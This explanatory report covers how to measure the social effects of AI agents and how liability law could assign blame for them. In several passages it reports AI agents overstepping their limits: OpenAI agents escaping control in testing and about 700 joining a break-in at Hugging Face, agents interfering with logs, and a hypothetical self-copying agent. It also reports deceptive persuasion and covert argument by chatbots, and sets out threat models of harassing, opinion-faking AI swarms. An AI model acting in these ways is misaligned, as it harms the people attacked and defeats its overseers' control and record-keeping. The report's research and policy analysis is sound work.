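The best model for measuring the social effects of AI agents is a study of accounts run by people. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, staff of the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, posed as Americans on Twitter and other platforms. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) measured how many of the agency's Twitter posts reached a group of voters and whether those voters changed their minds.

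The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and just before the election, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts, covering eight months, from every account these people followed, and used Twitter's list of Russian accounts to identify those posted by Russian accounts.

The researchers roughly estimated that at least one of the campaign's Russian posts appeared in the timelines of 32 million Americans, but 1% of the respondents received 70% of the posts, and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, and most of them probably favoured Donald Trump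 already.

Eady and colleagues then found that people with more Russian posts in their timelines had not moved further towards Trump since April. The estimated effect on the vote for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to +0.78.

Even an effect at the top of that interval would probably not have decided the election. If a net 0.78% of Twitter users had switched from Hillary Clinton to Trump, his lead among them would have grown by 1.56 points. Only about 21% of Americans used Twitter, so his lead among all voters would have grown by about 0.33 points, assuming Twitter users were as likely to vote as everyone else. To win, Clinton would have needed to overturn Trump's lead in several states, including Wisconsin, where it was 0.77 points.

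The study has important limits. The researchers knew which posts came from accounts that a person followed, but not which ones the person saw. They relied on Twitter to identify the Russian accounts, and they didn't study images, videos, other platforms or the hacking of politicians' emails. Exposure to the posts wasn't random, so Eady and colleagues don't claim that their estimate is causal. For instance, if the Russian accounts mostly reached people who would otherwise have become less supportive of Trump, the researchers could have missed a real effect. Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked.

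### What AI persuasion can do

A randomised trial solves the problem of who receives the message, because researchers assign people by chance to hear a persuasive message or not. With enough people, the two groups are alike in every other way, including ways nobody thought to measure, so any later difference in opinion too large to be luck must come from the message.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used randomized trials to compare how well AI models and skilled people persuade others. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. They were randomly assigned to talk to an AI that was trying to persuade them, a human who was trying to persuade them, or an AI that discussed something unrelated to politics.

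The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had outperformed them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

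In another of the trials, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. This matters for attribution because it shows an effect on what people did with their money as well as on their survey answers.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. There was no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

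These participants had agreed to sit through a conversation that lasted 14 minutes on average. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one that could search the web and write code, and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they divided the users at random into three groups:

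- One group's chatbot began to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally.
- Another group kept the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining users also kept the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on this question could be zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely significant under a one-sided test. The single open conversation moved support for the monthly payment by 21 points.

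This is partly because the covert message often didn't reach participants. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

Low exposure doesn't explain the whole gap between the effects of covert and open conversations. The covert instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected opinions only through those arguments, dividing its average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people who heard the argument because of the instruction. The open conversation's effect was 0.36, about five times as large. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open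 one, so the covert arguments may have been weaker because they were brief.

Velez and colleagues restrained their chatbot to avoid making users suspicious, and a company that trained a model specifically to persuade might have a larger effect. Users still rated the restrained version as more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to keep using it.

### From an experiment to an election

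The battery maker can't learn from either experiment how many votes the agents changed. An experiment measures what happens when somebody receives a message, but a campaign also has to get its message to people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore consider separately whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) write in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion leaves out reception, because participants have no choice about exposure.

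Suppose the opponent's agents had open conversations with voters, and each conversation had the 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues found. If 1% of voters had such a conversation, the campaign would shift the result by 0.21 points. To shift the result by the one point that decided the referendum, the campaign would need to reach almost 5% of voters. If the conversations took place months earlier and their effect faded as much as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the campaign would need to reach about a third of voters.

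That many conversations would be hard to arrange. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis which found that in the last week of September 2026, just over a month before the midterm elections, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting. People who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to have firm views already.

The 21 points may not apply to the referendum. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have settled opinions about it. People who live near a proposed plant may have argued about it for years, and the company would campaign in reply.

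The estimate also depends on what the opponent would have done without agents. The persuasion experiments compare an AI conversation with an irrelevant one, but a real campaign might have spent the same money on advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. If the opponent would otherwise have run such advertisements, the agents' contribution is only the difference between their effect and that of the advertisements.

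An experiment can therefore show that the company's account is possible, or that it would require an implausible number of conversations. An investigator needs data from the campaign itself to find out what it did.

### Comparisons that nobody randomised

Sometimes an accident assigns people to different conditions almost as well as a researcher would, creating a natural experiment. Suppose a software fault stopped the platform from displaying local groups in a third of the region's towns for the last two weeks of the campaign. If the fault had nothing to do with local politics, an investigator could compare votes in those towns with votes elsewhere. The comparison would measure the effect of everything in the groups, including posts by real neighbours, so the agents' posts would be only one possible explanation for any difference.

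Without such an accident, the investigator can use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in opinion in places that received the posts with the change in places that did not. For example, the investigator could make this comparison if the agents posted only in groups for the north of the region and a polling company asked people in both the north and the south about the plant before and after the campaign.

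| | Support before | Support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (agents posted) | 52% | 45% | −7 points |
| South (no agents) | 48% | 46% | −2 points |
| Difference | 4 points | −1 point | −5 points |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the south's 2-point fall in support from the north's 7-point fall, giving an effect of 5 points. An investigator who looked only at the north might blame the agents for all 7 points, although support also fell in the south, perhaps because the company announced poor results. Comparing only the final polls would suggest an effect of 1 point, because the north was friendlier to the plant at the start.

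This calculation assumes that without the agents, support in the north would also have fallen by 2 points. Nobody can observe that directly, but earlier polls can make it more or less believable. If support had risen and fallen together in the two halves for a year, the assumption is reasonable. If support in the north was already falling faster, part of the 5 points comes from that older trend. This problem is more likely when campaigns choose places where opinion is already turning.

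Eady and colleagues used a similar idea. They compared changes in each person's views, which removed the effect of fixed differences between people, such as Republicans receiving more Russian posts. The method could not account for anything else that changed during the campaign and affected heavily exposed people differently.

The same reasoning applies to share prices, where an event study uses the rest of the market as the comparison. Prices are updated every second, but opinions usually have to be measured by surveys. If each of the four polls in the table covered 1,000 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point effect would run from a fall of 11.2 points to a rise of 1.2, so the battery maker couldn't rule out that the agents had no effect.

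### How many people a study needs

The referendum turned on one percentage point, which is very hard to detect. Suppose researchers want to know whether a campaign lowered support from 50% to 49%, and can survey one group that received the posts and another that did not. The number of people needed in each group is:

- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.51) / 0.01²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, which limits how often the study would report an effect when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so it would detect a real 1-point effect four times out of five. The middle part measures how much yes-or-no answers vary between people, and 0.01 is the 1-point effect. The study therefore needs about 39,000 people in each group, or 78,000 in total.

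Halving the effect quadruples the number of people a study needs to detect it. If the posts moved the people who saw them by 1 point but only a quarter of the northern group saw any, the average effect on that group would be a quarter of a point, and the study would need more than 600,000 people in each group. Comparing people who saw the posts with people who didn't avoids this dilution, but they may also differ in other ways.

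A study needs fewer people if it tracks the same ones over time. Few voters change sides during a campaign, so changes in their answers vary much less from person to person than the answers themselves. This helps explain how Eady and colleagues could estimate an effect to within about one point either way with 1,496 people.

The covert persuasion experiment was too small to reliably detect a small effect. The final survey was completed by 2,566 participants, and the standard error of the effect was 1.36 points, which gave the study 80% power only for an effect of about 3.8 points or larger. To detect a 1-point effect with the same power, Velez and colleagues would have needed roughly 37,000 people. Their result is good evidence against a large covert effect, but they note that an effect as small as the one they measured could still matter in a close election.

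### When people influence one another

All of these comparisons assume that a message affects only the people who receive it. But people talk to one another about politics, so a message can also affect people who never received it, which statisticians call interference. Suppose a trial shows the warnings about drinking water to half the people in a town, and those readers' support for the plant falls by 4 points. Some of them tell neighbours in the other half, where support falls by 1 point. The trial would measure an effect of 3 points, which is too low for the readers and leaves out the effect on their neighbours.

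The same thing can happen in the difference-in-differences example. If people in the north repeated the warnings to relatives in the south, and this caused 1 point of the south's fall, the true effect in the north was 6 points, not 5. If southerners instead heard about the agents and supported the plant in protest, the comparison would exaggerate the effect in the north.

Researchers can reduce interference by assigning whole towns instead of individuals, since most people's conversations stay within their own town. But people in the same town tend to have similar views, so each additional person from that town provides less new information. If differences between towns account for just 1% of the variation in opinion, a study that surveys 1,000 people per town needs about 11 times as many people as one that assigns individuals. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about 430,000 people in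 each group. Surveying 50 people per town would reduce this to about 58,000 per group, but would require nearly 1,200 towns per group.

Sometimes no unexposed group remains. If national television reported the warnings about the water, every voter in the region could have heard them. An investigator could still compare people who saw many of the posts with people who saw few. But if the story lowered everyone's support by 3 points, that comparison would show no effect.

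Chatbots create the same difficulty because one company can change its model for all users at once. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. With the right surveys, a researcher could have compared how views changed among Grok's users and among users of other chatbots. But newspapers covered the episode, so users of other chatbots read about the claims too, probably in a more critical form.

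### Warnings about AI swarms

Agents that pose as a crowd would make interference part of their method. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about groups of AI agents that:

- keep the same identities and memories over time
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content
- adjust immediately to how people and platforms react
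- need little human oversight
- can operate on several platforms

Older networks of fake accounts often posted the same text at the same time, which made them easier to detect. A swarm of AI agents could give each account its own style and habits. It could join many communities and make an opinion seem popular in all of them, and people who adjust their views to match their peers might then adopt it. Schroeder and colleagues also describe swarms that harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, or that fill the web with false stories so that future AI models are trained on them.

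Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as things that could happen under certain conditions, and there is little evidence that they have happened. They point to deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but one person can make a deepfake, so this isn't evidence of a swarm. They also mention the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites. Few people visit those sites, and their main audience appears to be programs that collect text to train AI models. That may be a serious problem, but the network repeats the same articles, without the varied content and quick adjustment that define a swarm.

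Hackenburg and colleagues cite more recent reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. These systems respond to what people say, but this doesn't show that they coordinate with one another or operate with little human direction.

Sceptics doubt that better technology will make much difference. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that political opinions are hard to change, that people distrust political messages, and that messages compete for scarce attention. He also points out that researchers pay people to talk to persuasive AI models, and that it's unclear whether anyone would talk to them unpaid.

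The sceptics currently have the better evidence on changing votes. Russia's accounts reached millions of people without a detectable effect, and eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot had very little effect. But neither study tested a swarm of AI agents. The Russian campaign relied on human staff, and Velez and colleagues' chatbot spoke to each user alone, so it couldn't create the impression that everyone else agreed.

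Votes may also be the wrong thing to measure. To test for false consensus, researchers could ask people what they think most of their neighbours believe, and compare the answers with what the neighbours say they believe. To test for harassment, they could check whether journalists attacked by a swarm began to publish less than similar journalists who were not attacked.

A swarm of AI agents that learns from people's reactions would make its effect on opinion harder to measure. Suppose it sends more posts to people who seem to be changing their minds and stops posting to everyone else. The people who received the most posts would show the largest change in opinion, even if the posts had no effect. An investigator would need to know how the swarm chose its targets, which probably means obtaining the agents' logs.

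Both sides worry about trust. Simon thinks that people may lose faith in elections if they believe politicians are using AI to interfere, even if this rarely happens. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators might welcome exposure because it spreads confusion. When overseers announce that a swarm has been found, they should therefore also say how many people saw its posts and whether there is any evidence that the posts changed anything.

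### What data researchers can get

Platforms hold most of the information about who saw what, and outsiders have lost some of their access to it. Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for studying its platforms, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A researcher trying to repeat Eady and colleagues' study today would struggle to collect the posts.

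The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to obtain some of this data. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. These include Facebook's owner Meta, X (formerly Twitter) and TikTok. According to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine.

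Article 40 of the Act provides two kinds of access. For data that is already public, such as posts and the number of likes, researchers apply directly to the platform. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to check whether public data would be enough before they ask for more. Platforms disagree about what counts as public, and their application procedures vary widely. The Commission has fined X in a case about X's duty to provide public data.

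Researchers who want data that isn't public must apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status. Most applications end up with the Irish regulator, because most large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Katrin Weller, a researcher at the German social science institute GESIS, described the conditions in a talk reported by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Applicants must belong to an academic institution, have no commercial interest in the work and meet strict data security standards. They need a separate application for each platform, but they don't have to be based in the EU.

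The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The Act counts harm to elections and civic debate among these risks, so a study of AI agents in a French election could qualify, but one limited to an American election would not.

A platform's internal records might show which posts actually appeared on a user's screen, whereas Eady and colleagues could only list the posts that might have appeared. Researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. These tests are randomised trials when the company assigns users by chance, and some may already have changed how often people see political posts or posts from suspicious accounts.

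The route has produced little so far. The rules took effect on October 29, 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports 49 applications by May 19, 2026. In Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026), an official said that no researcher had yet obtained access. Weller said in mid-September that regulators had still not approved any of the requests.

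DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a research team that applied for TikTok data the day the application website opened and waited almost four months for an answer. The application failed on five of seven counts, including proof that the team was independent of commercial interests. Careful checks are reasonable when the data could reveal what individuals read, but a team that applies only after it suspects an influence campaign may not get the evidence until long after the election.

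Even complete platform records would show only what people saw and did on the platform. To learn whether the warnings about drinking water changed any votes, researchers would have to survey voters and get their permission to link the answers to their accounts. They would also need a survey about the plant from before the agents began posting, because people may misremember what they used to think.

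## How much proof is enough, and who must supply it

Overseers seldom get all the logs, trading records and surveys they want, so they have to decide whether to act on what they have. How sure they need to be depends on what they plan to do. For example, a forum can suspend an account on a suspicion far too weak to send its owner to prison.

| Decision | Usual standard of proof | Cost of acting against the wrong party | Cost of leaving the right party alone |
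|---|---|---|---|
| A platform suspends an agent | Reasonable suspicion, or whatever the terms of service allow | An honest user loses access for a while | The agent goes on doing harm |
| A court orders compensation | More likely than not in American and British courts, often higher elsewhere in Europe | A defendant pays for harm it didn't cause | The victim bears the loss |
| A court convicts someone of a crime | Beyond reasonable doubt | An innocent person may go to prison | An offender goes free and may offend again |
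| A government publicly accuses another state | No binding standard | Sanctions or retaliation hit a country that did nothing | The attacker has less reason to stop |

A simple calculation connects the costs to the standard. Let p be the probability that an overseer has found the right party, W the cost of acting against the wrong one, and M the cost of leaving the right one alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when:

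- p is greater than W / (W + M)

Suppose suspending a harmless trading agent for an hour costs its firm $10,000, and leaving a harmful one running costs other people $190,000. An exchange should then suspend any agent that is more than 5% likely to be harmful. In a civil case, a dollar wrongly paid is about as bad as a dollar wrongly withheld, so the threshold is 50%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, this makes convicting an innocent person ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one and puts the threshold at 91%, though courts generally refuse to put a number on reasonable doubt.

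The same evidence can be enough for one decision and not for another. Scott Shambaugh's 95% estimate that an agent was operating the MJ Rathbun account would be more than enough for a website that bans automated accounts. His 20% estimate that a person ordered or approved the attack would be far too low to convict the operator of ordering it.

Governments that accuse other states mostly set their own standards of proof. In a 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges against a state, but a government making a public accusation doesn't have to satisfy a court. Neither does a company, as when Anthropic attributed the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. False flags are a reason for caution, because they are meant to get the wrong country accused.

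The civil standard can also give odd results when a claim has several parts. Suppose the workers in the invented case show an 80% chance that the defendant's agent posted the false report, and a 60% chance that the report changed what happened to their jobs. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 48%. American judges normally tell jurors to decide each part separately, so the workers could win even though their whole case is more likely false than true.

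### Foreseeability and long chains

Even when an action passes the but-for test, a court may find its connection to the harm too remote to hold the defendant liable. American lawyers call the requirement of a close enough connection proximate cause. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen that kind of harm.

In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working. Hot metal ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, the oil caught fire, and the wharf burned. The fire would not have happened without the spill. But in 1961 the Privy Council, which then heard final appeals from Australia, ruled that the company in charge of the ship didn't have to pay for the fire damage, because it could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water.

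The owners of two other ships damaged in the same fire won their case in 1966. They had better evidence, which showed that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognised a small but real risk. Foreseeability therefore depends on evidence too, much of it about what the defendant knew.

Anyone who spreads a false report about a fire at a battery maker's plant can foresee that the share price will fall. It is harder to foresee that a lender will demand repayment and that the company will close a production line to find the money. The workers' lawyer could reply that such loan terms are common. But American and British courts rarely award compensation for purely financial losses that result from carelessness, even when they were foreseeable. The workers would have a better chance if the operator had lied deliberately.

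A defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. This matters for AI agents because nobody can predict every step an agent will take. An operator might not know which password an agent will steal, but still know that it may break into other people's computers.

### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in

California made an argument of this kind when it sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint attributes the attack to about 700 agents. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If enough of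 those incidents happened before July, OpenAI would struggle to call the attack a surprise.

The state has avoided some of the hardest questions about causation. It wants court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation of its Unfair Competition Law, so it doesn't have to show how much any particular person lost. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had sued OpenAI in September under California's computer-access law. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that the group also asked for an order instead of damages. Neither case is likely to settle how someone at the end of a long causal chain could win compensation.

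OpenAI says the advocacy group's lawsuit is "completely without merit". Its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that California appears to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The cases are also easier than most because OpenAI ran all the agents. Liu reports testimony that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, of which about 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the break-in. If 700 companies had each run one of the agents, California would have had to work out what each agent did. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026) raises the harder case of an agent that copies itself to a rented server, pays its own bills and no longer has an owner, but acknowledges that nobody has documented such an agent.

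A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Prosecutors and victims would therefore still need evidence of what people at the company knew. A proposal from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

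### What strict liability leaves to prove

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts have long applied this rule to dangerous activities such as blasting. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that the rule should extend to advanced AI because nobody can fully remove the risk to digital infrastructure. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged senators to consider strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. He pointed out that criminal laws traditionally depend on proving human intent, which is difficult when the system acts autonomously.

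Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove fault but still has to prove causation. Someone who says a company's blasting broke their window has to show that the blast broke it, but not that the company was careless. Similarly, a hospital whose computers failed would not have to prove that an AI company should have tested its agent better, but it would have to prove that the agent caused the failure, rather than a hacker or a broken disk.

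This would save victims a lot of work in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, where the argument is about what the company should have done. It would do little for the 300 workers, whose main difficulty is showing that they would otherwise have kept their jobs.

### Disclosure and presumptions in EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, combines strict liability with help in proving causation. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from December 9, which had left products launched that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

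The directive makes a product's manufacturer liable, and a business that sells someone else's AI agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer. Suppose a family buys an agent to run its heating. While the family is away in January, the heating goes off, the pipes freeze and burst, and the house floods. The family suspects the agent but can't see its log.

Under Article 9, if the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose its relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, rather than as a million lines of raw log. The company can ask for the family's evidence on similar terms.

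Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. It then requires courts to presume that a product was defective in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or reasonably foreseeable use.

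If the heating company refuses to produce the log, the court will presume that the agent was defective. Another part of Article 10 covers whether the defect caused the flood. The court presumes that it did if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Burst pipes are typical of a fault that turns off the heating in winter.

Article 10 also covers cases where the log is complete but the family can't interpret it. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove a defect or a causal link, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely, the court must presume it. According to the directive's introduction, in a text published by the Council of the European Union, claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to show that they face such difficulties.

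The presumption helps claimants more in some countries than in others. According to the introduction, national courts often require a high degree of probability. A claimant whose evidence makes a causal link 60% likely might lose under that standard but win with the presumption. In Ireland, where civil claimants need only show that the link is more likely than not, the same claimant might not need the presumption.

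The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that a power cut turned off the heating in the whole street that night. But it can't reduce what it owes by showing that someone else contributed to the damage. Under Article 13, if a hacker exploited a defect in the agent to turn off the heating, the company is still liable to the family for the whole loss.

The introduction also says that courts should presume a product is defective if it lacks the means to log its operation when the law requires it. This may not help many victims of AI agents soon, since the AI Act's logging duties don't start until December 2027. Claimants also have three years to sue after they learn about the damage, the defect and who is liable, and a company that keeps its logs for only six months will have deleted them before that period ends.

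### What the directive doesn't cover

The directive would not help the 300 workers. It covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, and the financial losses that result from these, but not lost wages alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same limit to a bank customer whose agent loses money. In October JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear such losses if they gave an agent their login details.

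Companies can't claim compensation under the directive either, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. A manufacturer also isn't liable if it never put the product on the market or into service, which would probably exclude agents that escape during internal tests. Article 9 requires only the defendant to disclose evidence. If a family sues the company that sold it an agent, but the model's supplier has the logs, the family has to rely on national rules to get them.

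National governments also have to put the directive into their own laws. On December 4, five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Until Austria has put the directive into law, claimants there will generally be unable to rely on it against a private company.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume causation and order AI providers to produce evidence, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable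 agreement" among member states. The formal withdrawal notice followed on October 6, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

The break-ins of 2026 have revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development, which would include escapes like OpenAI's. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, has taken the same view. But the AI Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, so a victim who wants compensation needs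 a different legal basis for a claim.

### Liability by market share

Sometimes victims know what kind of product harmed them but not who made it. Judith Sindell developed a tumour she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years nobody could tell which one had made her mother's pills. The trial court dismissed Sindell's claims because she could not identify the manufacturer.

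California already had a rule for small groups of suspects. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards the plaintiff, and a shot hit him in the eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot wasn't his. Neither could, so both were liable for the full damages. But Sindell's lawsuit involved only a handful of the 200 companies, and perhaps none of them had made the pills.

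In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California found another solution. If Sindell sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each company would have to pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it didn't start making DES until after Sindell was born.

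Suppose 1,000 women each suffer $1 million of harm and one company sold 30% of the pills. The company pays $300,000 in each case, or $300 million in total. Its pills harmed about 300 of the women, so the total matches the harm it caused, even though nobody knows which women took its pills.

Justice Frank Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay even if it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. He also complained that the majority hadn't said what counted as a substantial share. The Supreme Court of California later held, in 1985, that one manufacturer's 10% share was not enough.

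Suppose a watermark shows that a particular model wrote the false report about the battery maker, and 1,000 operators had agents running on that model. It would be unfair to make each operator pay a thousandth of the damages, because 999 of them had nothing to do with the report, whereas every DES company in the case had sold the drug that Sindell blamed. The agents also had different instructions and permissions, so they didn't all present the same risk, as pills made from the same formula would.

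The rule would fit better if the defect were in the model itself. Suppose several companies host copies of one open-weight model that sometimes deletes customers' photographs, and the victims can't tell which company hosted the agent they used. A court could divide the damages by the number of tasks each company handled, but those shares would be wrong if the companies' error rates differed. For example, if two companies each handled half the tasks, and a safety filter cut one company's deletions to a ninth of the other's, that company would cause 10% of the damage but pay 50%. The court could correct this by letting each company prove its own error rate.

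Market-share liability wouldn't help much with the trading agents that crashed the battery maker's shares, because regulators can usually find out who sold. A court that treated each sale as a cause under the NESS test could divide the damages in proportion to the size of each sale.

A court could also award a share of the damages when causation itself is in doubt. In an earlier example, the workers' evidence gave a 45% chance that the report had made the difference. Under the usual standard, they would get nothing at 45% but full compensation at 51%. If a court instead awarded 45% of their losses, operators would pay roughly the right total over many such cases. This would work only if the probabilities were reliable, and most courts don't divide damages this way.

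### Whether operators should carry the burden

Operators choose an agent's model, its permissions and what its log records. If a victim must prove the whole case, an operator can protect itself by not keeping records. An operator can also insure against claims and pass the cost on to its customers, which a worker who has lost a job can't do. The court in *Sindell* gave similar reasons for making manufacturers pay when nobody can identify which of them made the product that caused the harm, and added that liability encourages them to make safer products.

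Even a state government can find it hard to get the records. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has published detailed reports and cooperated constructively with the attorney general. The agents also tried to interfere with logs, according to testimony Liu describes. A victim without subpoena power would have much less chance of finding out what happened.

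But an innocent operator may be unable to clear itself. Suppose one of 1,000 operators ran the agent that posted the false report, and a court presumes that any operator without a complete log is responsible. If 5% of the innocent operators have lost their logs through ordinary faults, the court will wrongly presume that about 50 of them are responsible. Even if the guilty operator also has no log, about 50 of the 51 operators presumed responsible will be innocent.

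The burden would also be heavier for small operators. A one-person business can store its logs cheaply, but it can't easily pay experts to interpret them in court. Some operators like this would stop using agents, or would rent them only from large companies that promised to cover any claims. Januschewsky, who builds software alone, argues that the new product liability rules matter more than the AI Act for small Austrian developers.

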